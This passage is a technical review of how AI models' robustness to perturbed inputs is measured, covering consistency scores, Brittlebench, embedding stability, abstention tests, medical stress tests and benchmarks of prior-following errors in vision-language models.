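$K$ is the number of versions, including the original. Strict accuracy also requires the shared answer to be correct. Other scores give partial credit. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses the share of versions that receive the most common answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the probability that two randomly chosen versions receive the same answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses a score based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

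The table shows all four scores for one question with 24 versions. In the first case, one answer differs from the other 23. In the second, the model gives each of two answers 12 times.

| Score | 23 answers to 1 | 12 answers to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Agreement between random pairs | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Entropy-based score | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Strict agreement | 0 | 0 |

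The entropy-based score is high even when answers are split equally, because it reaches zero only if all 24 answers differ. With four options that cannot happen, so the score never falls below 0.56. Strict agreement has the opposite fault of being too harsh, since it counts one deviation in 24 as much as twelve.

A model that always chooses option A gets full marks on all four scores, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports task performance alongside agreement. Strict accuracy avoids the problem by checking whether the answers are correct. *VAR-MATH* (2025) applies it to maths problems that each come in up to five versions, with different numbers and different correct answers. A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every version.

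Strict accuracy looks alarmingly low next to ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each version of a question, independently of the others. If there are 24 versions, the probability that it is right on all of them is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. With six versions it is 53%. A strict score therefore needs the number of versions beside it, and scores based on different numbers of versions are not comparable.

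Real answers are rarely independent, because some questions are easy in every version and others are hard. A model that is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest averages 90%, and its strict accuracy is also 90%. A model could also average 90% but fail at least one version of every question, which would make its strict accuracy 0. The independence baseline of 8%, the strict accuracy expected if answers were independent, lies between these limits.

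*FREAK* (2026), a benchmark for mistakes about fine details in images, presented the options of each question in all six possible orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average accuracy of 42.7% and a "consistency accuracy" of 33.0%, which presumably means that it was right in all six orders on 33.0% of the questions. Independent answers would have given only about 0.6%, so the model's answers were far from independent, but its score was still about ten points below the 42.7% that perfect consistency would have given. OpenAI's o4-mini had nearly the same average accuracy, 41.6%, but a consistency accuracy of only 27.6%.

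Strict scoring also filters out lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) gives the probability of guessing correctly ten times out of ten as 0.0000001, which corresponds to five options per question. This figure also assumes that the guesses are independent, but a model that always guesses A will pass any question where A is right in every version.

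More accurate prompts may also be more stable, as *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found for prompts with higher average performance. However, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found prompts with similar accuracy but very different flip rates.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model may fail a question because the question is hard, or because this particular wording throws it off. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate these causes with the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question, and $P$ the version of the prompt, with the original counted as one version. Then

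$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

The tester calculates the difficulty term by averaging each question's results over all versions and taking the variance of those averages. The sensitivity term is the average of the variances within each question. The invented results below are for four questions, each in four versions.

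| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Extra spaces | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a variance of 0.125, which is the difficulty term. The variances in the last column average 0.125, which is the sensitivity term. The two terms add up to 0.25, the variance of all 16 results. Prompt sensitivity accounts for half of the total, and Romanou and colleagues call this fraction the brittleness score. Accuracy is 50% in every column, so comparing accuracy across columns would not have revealed any instability.

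The brittleness score is a share of the variance, and a large share can come from very few questions. Suppose a model is right on 98 of 100 questions in every version, and right on the other two in half of the versions. Its brittleness score is 0.51, almost the same as in the table, although only 2% of its questions are unstable, compared with half in the table.

The score also doesn't distinguish scattered flips from a uniform loss. If typos made the model answer all four questions wrong, but it answered them correctly in every other version, the score would be 1, because no question would be harder than another. An ordinary accuracy score would show the loss.

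The formula above also assumes that the same prompt always produces the same result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose a model is right on a question in 80% of runs, whichever version it receives. If a tester runs each of four versions once, the results will often be mixed. The variance within the question will average 0.12, and the tester using the formula will attribute all of it to the prompt, even though the version makes no difference.

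The full formula has a third term for the variation between runs of the same prompt. Estimating it requires several runs per prompt, but Romanou and colleagues made only one, so they treat the prompt's share as an upper bound. The problem is small for their open models, which they scored by the probability the model assigns to each option, because this method involves no random choice. It is greater for the commercial models, which they could reach only through the companies' interfaces.

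Flip rates have the same weakness. In the 80% example, two runs of the same prompt would differ in correctness 32% of the time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated each multiple-choice question ten times and found low consistency in small models' answers.

A flip rate is hard to interpret without a control in which nothing changes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures "sampling stability" by rerunning the same prompt and "perturbation stability" by changing irrelevant details. Huang and Zhang compare each replay with a matched control that omits the user's objection.

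### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and ran a smaller test on three other open models. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects, and GPQA, which contains very hard science questions.

The 15 kinds of perturbation fell into four groups. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces and dropped function words such as "of". Padding put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Added context included a persona or an emotional appeal. The fourth group was paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Some changes were heavy; for example, the default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling, a far higher rate than in most people's typing.

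Three experts judged a sample of question pairs, and GPT-5 judged 2,400, to check that the riskiest word-level changes preserved the meaning. GPT-5 found five pairs in which the change had removed or altered something essential, a preservation rate of 99.8%. In one type of failure, splitting "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

The 99.8% rate may be too high. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 94% of the pairs both judged. If GPT-5 also found almost no failures among those pairs, most of the remaining 6% must be pairs the experts considered altered. Even a 6% failure rate would explain only part of the larger losses, but it could explain much of a loss of four or five points.

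The table gives the largest average loss of accuracy in each group, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | none |

Putting quotation marks around the text cut Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of 21.6 points. The model lost about half of its accuracy and scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. This loss is probably the source of the figure of about 21% in the paper's conclusion, although the maximum given in its abstract is 12%. One loss was larger in the paper's results for prompts with solved examples, where the same quotation marks cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 49.4%.

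Claude Opus 4.5 started at 78.6% and lost most from random runs of extra spaces. GPT-5 started at 74.0% and lost most from typos, which lowered its score by 9.3 points (95% interval 4.1 to 17.2). The interval is wide because the effect varied greatly between benchmarks. Both models are from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, a setting that allows very little reasoning before it answers, so its results may not hold in normal use.

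Twelve of the 15 perturbations were not padding, and GPT-5's accuracy was between 68.3% and 70.4% under ten of those twelve. Split words, a persona and a careful paraphrase all lowered accuracy by about the same amount, even though they are very different changes. GPT-5 may lose a few points whenever the wording changes at all, or the runs may have differed from the baseline run in some way unrelated to the perturbations. Random variation between runs is a less likely cause, since it mostly averages out over thousands of questions. Repeating the baseline would help to decide between these explanations.

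Reasoning helped only slightly. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 work through the questions step by step, three of the most harmful word-level changes lowered its score by 2.4 points instead of 2.8.

Applying one perturbation to one benchmark changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in their order, although Tran describes it as the rate at which two models swap places. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap in just one pair counts as a change, even if the two models are nearly equal.

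The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is unchanged, better shows how large the changes are. Among six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Without solved examples, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, a slightly larger change than one such swap. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, roughly the effect of one model falling three places.

Perturbations accounted for about half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares depend on the perturbations used, and harsher ones would raise them. The shares also don't reflect switches from one wrong answer to another, because $Y$ is 0 both times. An upper bound on the prompt's share of the variance in correctness is therefore not an upper bound on how often answers change.

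For MMLU and GPQA, the perturbations accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models already know the material about equally well, so they differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA the smaller models may be guessing on many questions, and a trivial change can easily change a guess.

The effect can be much larger when the model has to write its answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied split words such as "numbe r" from the prompt into its code, so the code failed to run even where its logic was sound.

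### Stability of internal image representations

A perturbation can alter a model's internal processing without changing its answer. Many vision models first turn an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use to name the object or estimate distances. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure how much editing an image changes its embedding.

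They treat each embedding as an arrow of length 1 from a common centre. Several versions of an image, such as JPEG files at different levels of compression, give several arrows. Liu and colleagues compare three measures of their spread:

- **Cosine measure:** one minus the smallest cosine between any two arrows, divided by two.
- **Euclidean measure:** the largest distance between any two arrow tips, divided by two.
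- **DivergenceRadius:** the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the tips.

On all three, higher values mean less robustness. Liu and colleagues set five requirements for a good measure. It should stay between 0 and 1. It should never fall when the tester adds more versions of the image. It should be 0 if every version has the same embedding as the original. It should be 1 if the arrows of some set of versions cancel out exactly. It should not change if the whole embedding space is rotated, because rotation preserves the distances between embeddings.

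The measures give different values for three arrows of length 1 that point out from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart. The arrows cancel out, so the value should be 1. The cosine measure is only 0.75, because the smallest cosine is −0.5. The Euclidean measure is 0.87. It is always the square root of the cosine measure, so the two put images in the same order. Only DivergenceRadius gives 1, because the smallest ball around the three tips is centred on the middle of the circle and has a radius of 1.

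The difference has mattered little in practice so far. No perturbation in the experiments spread the embeddings that widely, and Liu and colleagues kept the cosine measure alongside their own. They tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families with nine kinds of edit. Vision transformers, a newer design, were consistently more stable than ResNets of similar size and training. Average accuracy on edited images fell roughly in a straight line as either measure rose, so a tester can estimate the loss of accuracy on new images without labelling them.

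The five properties don't rule out a useless model. A model that gave every image the same embedding would score a perfect 0, just as one that always chooses option A has a flip rate of 0. How far an embedding moves also doesn't determine whether the answer flips. An embedding near the boundary between "dog" and "wolf" can cross it after a tiny shift, while one far from any boundary can move a long way without changing the answer.

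## Deciding which response to a perturbed input is correct

A flip rate counts every changed answer as a fault, which is wrong for edits that should change the answer, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog. Before calculating a score, the tester has to decide for each perturbed input whether the model should keep its answer, change it to a specific new one, or report that the input supports no single answer.

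The table applies these rules to the side-on photo of a dog and the question "How many legs does this animal have?"

| Perturbation | Rule | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | Same answer | Four |
| Paraphrased question | Same answer | Four |
| Fifth leg added to the dog | New answer | Five |
| Photo replaced by one of a bird | New answer | Two |
| Photo replaced by a black rectangle | No supported answer | No animal is visible |
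| Caption says "three legs", and the prompt doesn't say which source to trust | No supported answer | Image and caption disagree |

Whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on the question as well as the edit. Making a dog's collar red in an image doesn't change how many legs the dog has, but it does change the answer to "What colour is the collar?"

Many robustness tests use only the same-answer rule. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), for example, shifted images by a few pixels and rephrased questions, and found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers.

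### Why stability is not enough

A VLM that ignored the image and answered from the question alone would pass every stability test that alters only the image. But if an edit changes the correct answer, the model can be right about at most one of the two versions, so it would fail every test that requires both answers to be correct.

Ordinary training may do little to prevent this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The gap between their training losses is

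$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question, and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The gap is the information the image adds once the question is known. If nearly all the dogs in the training photos have four visible legs, the image adds almost no information, and a model that doesn't use the photo has almost the lowest possible loss.

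Ahmed and colleagues used ten collections of images, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. That figure includes lucky guesses, which are more likely when a correct answer from any of the five models counts.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) estimates that VLMs hardly respond to image perturbations on 40% to 97% of test items. A stability test would count most of these items as successes. Robot policies can similarly look robust to reworded instructions because, as *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) argues, they may rely little on the instructions. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) recommends detecting such cases by comparing failure rates when the image, the text or both change.

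*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) also scores stability and sensitivity, but separately, for nine models that rate how well a caption fits an image. The rating should stay the same when the caption is paraphrased and fall when the caption is changed to give the wrong object, colour or count. SigLIP and SigLIP2 did badly on both tests. Their ratings changed more under paraphrase than those of the best models, and they sometimes rated a falsified caption above the original written by a person. A model that reacts strongly to changes in wording may therefore still miss changes in meaning.

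### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that already included the distinction between the first two rules. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, while a directional expectation test makes a change that should affect it in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues based both on metamorphic testing in software engineering, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs. As with flip rates, the tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs.

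One task was to judge whether tweets to airlines were positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another should not change the judgement, but Google's commercial service failed this invariance test on 20.8% of tweets. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make the judgement more positive, but the service failed this directional test on 34.6% of tweets.

The insult test is lenient, because a model that ignored the added sentence would pass. A directional test can be stricter if it specifies the new answer. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. If both questions are about the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in only one, the correct answer becomes "different".

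They also changed people's names. When the name changed in only one of the two questions, the language models BERT and RoBERTa failed to answer "different" in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. When the same name changed in both questions, so the answer should have stayed the same, they failed in 11.8% and 9.4%. A model that recognised the original questions as equivalent but ignored names entirely would always fail when one name changed and never fail when both did.

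### Excessive invariance

Training a model to be stable can make it miss changes that alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) make this argument about worst-case robustness, which requires a model to keep its answer under every change smaller than a budget $b$. This requirement is safe only if no change within the budget alters the correct answer.

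Suppose a change of size 0.3 is enough to turn a particular handwritten 3 into a 5, and training requires a model to keep its answer under changes of up to 0.4. A model that meets this requirement around the original 3 must also call the new digit a 3, so meeting the requirement causes the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a change alters the model's answer but barely affects the input's meaning.

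In one study, researchers asked 40 people to label altered digits to find out whether the digits had really changed, and required 70% agreement. Models with more training against ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with these people less. Most of the evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, so the size of the effect in today's large models is uncertain. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes an earlier version of the argument and credits the underlying idea to Jacobsen and colleagues.

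The argument applies to stability training that measures changes in pixels, not to all stability training. The size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Fog over the whole photo of the dog can alter the pixels more than an extra leg does, so a budget large enough to cover the fog may also cover the leg. Training on fog alone would not require the model to ignore the extra leg.

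### When the input supports no answer

The third rule applies to text as well as images. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. They tested 20 language models and found that extra training in reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average.

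For VLMs, the simplest test is to ask about an image without supplying one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) used this test on models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in benchmarks, the rate for most models was between 90% and 100%.

Asadi and colleagues also calculated each model's retention ratio with the images removed, which they call the "mirage score". Here, a high value is a cause for concern. Four leading models retained 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. The score is not corrected for chance, so part of this retained accuracy comes from guessing.

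If a question requires the image, a correct answer without it must come from luck, from hints in the wording or the options, or from memory of the test. None of these would help with a new patient's X-ray. Asadi and colleagues showed how much hints can help by training a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Outside a benchmark, a confident answer without the image also hides a failed upload.

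If declining counts as the correct response to a perturbed input, a model that declined everything would score perfectly, so the tester also has to count refusals on valid inputs. Ahmed and colleagues trained vision-language models to decline when the image was blank or belonged to another question. The models treated 45% to 88% of such images as real evidence before training, and 3% to 18% afterward. But across four training runs of one model, the resulting versions declined 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

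### Five health stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied five stress tests to leading models, using multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Most questions in the first test pair a short case description with an image. The other four tests use NEJM questions that depend on the image, including 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without it. These questions have five options, so random guessing scores 20%. The last column shows what lowers a model's robustness score, which combines all five tests.

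| Stress test | GPT-5's accuracy | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove all images | NEJM 80.9% → 67.6%; JAMA 86.6% → 82.9% | Accuracy lost without images |
| 2. Remove images that clinicians judged necessary | 66.3% → 37.7% | Accuracy above 20% without images |
| 3. Reorder the options, without images | 37.7% → 32.0% | Accuracy lost |
| 4. Replace the four wrong options with irrelevant ones | Without images 37.7% → 20.0%; with images 66.3% → 90.9% | Accuracy lost without images, or gained with them |
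| 5. Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option | 83.3% → 51.7% | Accuracy lost |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7% on questions that supposedly required it, so it was using something in the text. Its score fell to chance when all the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones, which suggests that it had relied on the particular set of options. The models may have declined to answer less often than usual because every prompt required a reply containing only the index and content of an option. GPT-4o still refused often and scored 3.4%, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that refusing may be the more appropriate response.

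In the image-swap test, the expected answer changes to the disease in the new image. Gu and colleagues read the large drops in accuracy as evidence that models rely on memorised pairings of images and answers. But GPT-5 did not behave like a model that ignores images. It was right on 83.3% of the original questions and 51.7% of the swapped ones, whereas repeating its old answers would have made it right on at most 16.7% after the swap.

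Some errors also look more like misreadings of the new image than repeats of the old answer. In one example, an image of a cerebral aneurysm replaced one of a Chiari malformation, a defect at the base of the skull. All five models answered "Paget disease", which matched neither image. Gu and colleagues concede that the new images may have been harder. Counting how many wrong answers repeat the old diagnosis would help to distinguish these explanations.

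### What the averaged score mixes

Gu and colleagues convert the result of each test into a fragility value $f_i$ between 0 and 1 and average them:

$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(1 - f_i)$$

This average combines incompatible rules. If a question requires the image, a model that uses images properly should lose accuracy when the image is removed. Both tests include NEJM questions, but the first penalises that loss and the second penalises a model for losing too little accuracy. GPT-4o had the largest drop on NEJM in the first test, from 66.9% to 37.3%, probably in part because it refused to answer, yet its refusals received full marks in the second.

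The fourth test has a similar internal conflict. One variant replaces a wrong option with "Unknown". The paper marks "Unknown" as correct in the examples it shows without images, but its accuracy figures still count the original diagnosis as correct. If the examples are right, every answer counted in GPT-5's 42.9% accuracy on this variant is wrong. The test also penalises GPT-5 for doing better with images when the wrong options are made irrelevant, even though any competent doctor would also do better.

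The formula gives about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for GPT-4o on the published results. Yet GPT-5 identified the disease in the swapped images more often, with 51.7% accuracy against GPT-4o's 41.7%. GPT-4o scores a perfect 1.00 on that test because its accuracy rose from only 36.7%, while GPT-5 scores 0.68. A program that picked options at random would score about 1.00 on all five tests, since its accuracy would stay near 20%.

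Gu and colleagues present the declining average as a sign that newer models are becoming more brittle. The individual tests reveal real weaknesses, but the average cannot support that conclusion, because low accuracy raises the score and the same behaviour counts both for and against a model.

### Checking the expected answers

Someone, usually a human annotator, has to confirm that the legs can still be counted after the blur, or that the new scan shows the disease in the answer key. For the image-swap test, Gu and colleagues found candidate pictures through Google Image Search and manually checked each one against its disease label.

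People agree less when the right response is to decline. Ahmed and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether a response treated an invalid image as real evidence, and compared its verdicts with 420 human labels. Their two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 cases with a blank image, but on 46 of 140 with a genuine but wrong image of the same general kind. The second kind is much harder to judge because a response about the wrong patient's X-ray could be describing either that X-ray or an imagined one, whereas a black rectangle clearly shows no lung.

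Another check is a human baseline, in which people answer the same perturbed questions. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people recognised nearly all the rotated objects, so the rotation had not destroyed the evidence. A low human score would suggest that the perturbation was too severe or the expected answer wrong. But a model can beat the baseline without using the evidence, as the text-only model did when it outscored radiologists.

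Human labels are expensive, so some researchers use other models as the reference. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) start with a labelled photo and alter it step by step to make the tested model fail. After each step, three large vision models classify the image. The researchers stop when a majority of the three no longer gives the original label, or after 50 steps, and keep the last version that the majority still labelled correctly. The robustness score is the retention ratio, which is accuracy on these altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 76.3% to 30.6%, a score of 40%.

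This method can produce harder tests than a fixed set of corruptions. One training technique, SIN, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 45.2%, but left its score on the new test at 40%. The method is circular, however, because the pool's vote determines both which images are kept and which answers count as correct. If a harmless change confuses the pool, the image is excluded, so the test can't measure whether a model handles such changes better than the pool does. If an edit turns a cat into a dog but the pool is too invariant to register the change and still votes "cat", a model that correctly answers "dog" is marked wrong.

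Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are biased towards the pool and that the pool may be weak in areas such as medical imaging. They argue that this bias is preferable to a fixed dataset's. Their results hardly changed when they used different image generators, but the circularity comes from the pool, so this doesn't test it.

Taking a majority vote among judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time produce a wrong majority in 2.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if they always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of language models used as judges were about as correlated across companies as within one, so choosing judges from several companies is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors. Mixing leading commercial models with open ones worked best among the combinations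 tested.

Shared errors also distort the scores of the models being judged. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it sometimes rejected their correct answers. The paper recommends checking each judge's grades for each tested model against answers known to be correct.

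## Inputs that contradict what the model has learned

When a tester edits an input to contradict a model's prior, they know in advance to watch for the wrong answer that the prior suggests. These mistakes are called prior-following errors, and testers report their frequency alongside accuracy.

### Building the pairs

The tester starts with a fact that the model has very probably learned, such as that strawberries are red. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) took some of its objects from a psychology dataset in which people listed the typical attributes of things, and kept those for which at least 30% of the people named the same colour. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2025) checked the models themselves by giving each one unfinished sentences without an image, such as "The wolf is howling at the", and discarding those for which the model already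 preferred the unusual ending. Checking the model is safer, since its associations may differ from people's.

The tester then changes only that fact. To turn a strawberry blue, Golovanevsky and colleagues used a segmentation program to find the fruit's outline and shifted only the hue inside it, which preserved the texture and shading. The original image stays in the test as the clean input.

Researchers also have to check the inputs they create. Alzahrani and colleagues inspected every pair in their CounterCount dataset by hand and regenerated any in which the edited part was unclear. Ortu and colleagues had two language models rate their sentences, then compared the ratings for 20 items with those of two people.

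Finally, the tester sorts the answers. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, label each one as correct, biased (it matches the prior) or other, and define

$$\text{prior-following error rate} = \frac{\text{answers that match the prior}}{\text{all scored answers}}$$

The denominator includes correct answers, so a low rate can mean either that a model is accurate or that it makes other kinds of mistakes.

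### CounterCount

CounterCount contains 554 pairs of images, covering 379 subjects from parrots to cars and logos. An image generator draws an ordinary picture, such as a parrot with two legs, then edits it to show four legs while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. Most of the counts are small, because VLMs are worse at counting large numbers of things even when they have no prior expectation of the number.

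In the main test, each question has four options: the correct count, the usual count and two others. For the four-legged parrot, the options are two, three, four and five. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 VLMs, showed every image to 25 people and took the majority vote as the human answer.

| | Ordinary images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 16 VLMs, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |

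On the edited images, the models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers and another wrong count in 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The options did not create this pattern, because the results were similar when the models had to complete a sentence without being given options. Their accuracy was then 46.8%, and about 74% of their errors were the usual count.

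Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored highest on edited images. Both commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 (47.5%) and GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse. These scores may be lower than the models would achieve in normal use, because Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for the main comparison and limited each response to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Within most families of open models, the larger models were more accurate on edited images, but in the Gemma-3 family they were less accurate.

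Removing a part misled the models far more often than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, and for 22–36% of those with a part added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. A model might also treat the missing leg as hidden behind another one, as legs often are in ordinary photos.

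Accuracy also varied widely between categories, averaging 20% on edited images of bugs and 82% on edited images of housing. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the bugs but only 9% of the houses. The strength of the prior probably explains part of this gap, since insects always have six legs while a cottage can easily have three chimneys. But bugs also have more parts to count, and each category contains only 30 to 40 pairs.

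Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the errors. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, for the multiple-choice questions on the edited images.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Answers with the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
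| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The warning also told the models to count only what they saw, but their average accuracy reached only 53.8%. The reasoning result is the least certain because it comes from a single run of four open models whose answers were partly random. None of these changes recovered much more than a tenth of the 42 points the models had lost.

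Another experiment replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the image, and that was enough for them to recall its usual number of legs.

### PriVE-Bench

PriVE-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, tests priors about more than counting. It has 1,469 altered images in five areas. Some lack an expected part, some have an unusual number of parts, and others show a changed fashion logo or a common object with an unconventional attribute. For the medical images, the researchers copied the tumour region from one type of MRI scan into another type of scan of the same brain slice. The model has to notice that the tumour's contrast doesn't match the surrounding tissue.

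The table shows averages over eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The last three columns refer to the altered images and add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Area | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, altered images | Prior-following errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% | 3.9% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% | 5.1% |
| Fashion | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 2.1% |
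| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 0.6% |
| Medical scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% | 6.2% |

The prior-following error rate for counting on PriVE-Bench is twice the 39.1% found with CounterCount, but the two rates are not comparable. As a stress test, PriVE-Bench's prompts include the usual fact before the question about the image. The models tested on it are also older.

On an ordinary image, the usual answer is the correct one, so the accuracy in the first column is also the rate at which models give the usual answer. The rate of prior-following errors is the equivalent figure for altered images. For common objects, the rate fell from 85.7% on ordinary images to 45.5% on altered ones, so the alteration often changed the answer. For counting, it fell only from 83.1% to 77.9%, so most answers were the same whatever the image showed.

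For medical scans, the models gave the usual answer slightly more often when the scan had been altered (59.2%) than when it had not (53.4%). This would be expected if they couldn't detect the alterations at all, so their errors are weak evidence that a prior overrode something they had seen. Accuracy on altered scans can also be misleading. Gemma-3-12B had the highest accuracy of the eight models, at 66.8%, but it gave the usual answer to about 30% of the scans whether they were altered or not. It apparently just tended to answer that something was wrong.

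The accuracies on ordinary images are uncertain in some areas. The 348 altered images of common objects came from only 58 originals, so a few difficult originals could considerably lower the accuracy in the first column. This may be why GPT-5 scored higher on altered common objects (85.1%) than on ordinary ones (72.6%).

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a clearer view of the altered region would help. A magnified panel raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and a cropped image raised GPT-5's by 4.5. For each of the six open models, the better of these two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. In counting, where a clearer view doesn't help much if the model doesn't count the parts, the magnified panel lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points.

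Showing the ordinary and altered images side by side improved the overall accuracy of seven of the eight models, including GPT-5, which gained 7.8 points. But accuracy on missing parts fell, perhaps because the ordinary image biased the models toward answering as if the part were there.

### Questions about what is usually true

A model should not always answer from the image. The correct answer to "What colour are most strawberries?" is "red", even if the image shows a blue one. Golovanevsky and colleagues tested this with Visual CounterFact, a dataset of 575 pairs of images with altered colours and 877 pairs with altered sizes, such as a fly drawn larger than a strawberry. They asked each question in two forms, one about "this" object and one about "most" objects of its kind. The table gives the accuracy on the colour questions.

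| Model | "This", ordinary image | "This", altered image | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

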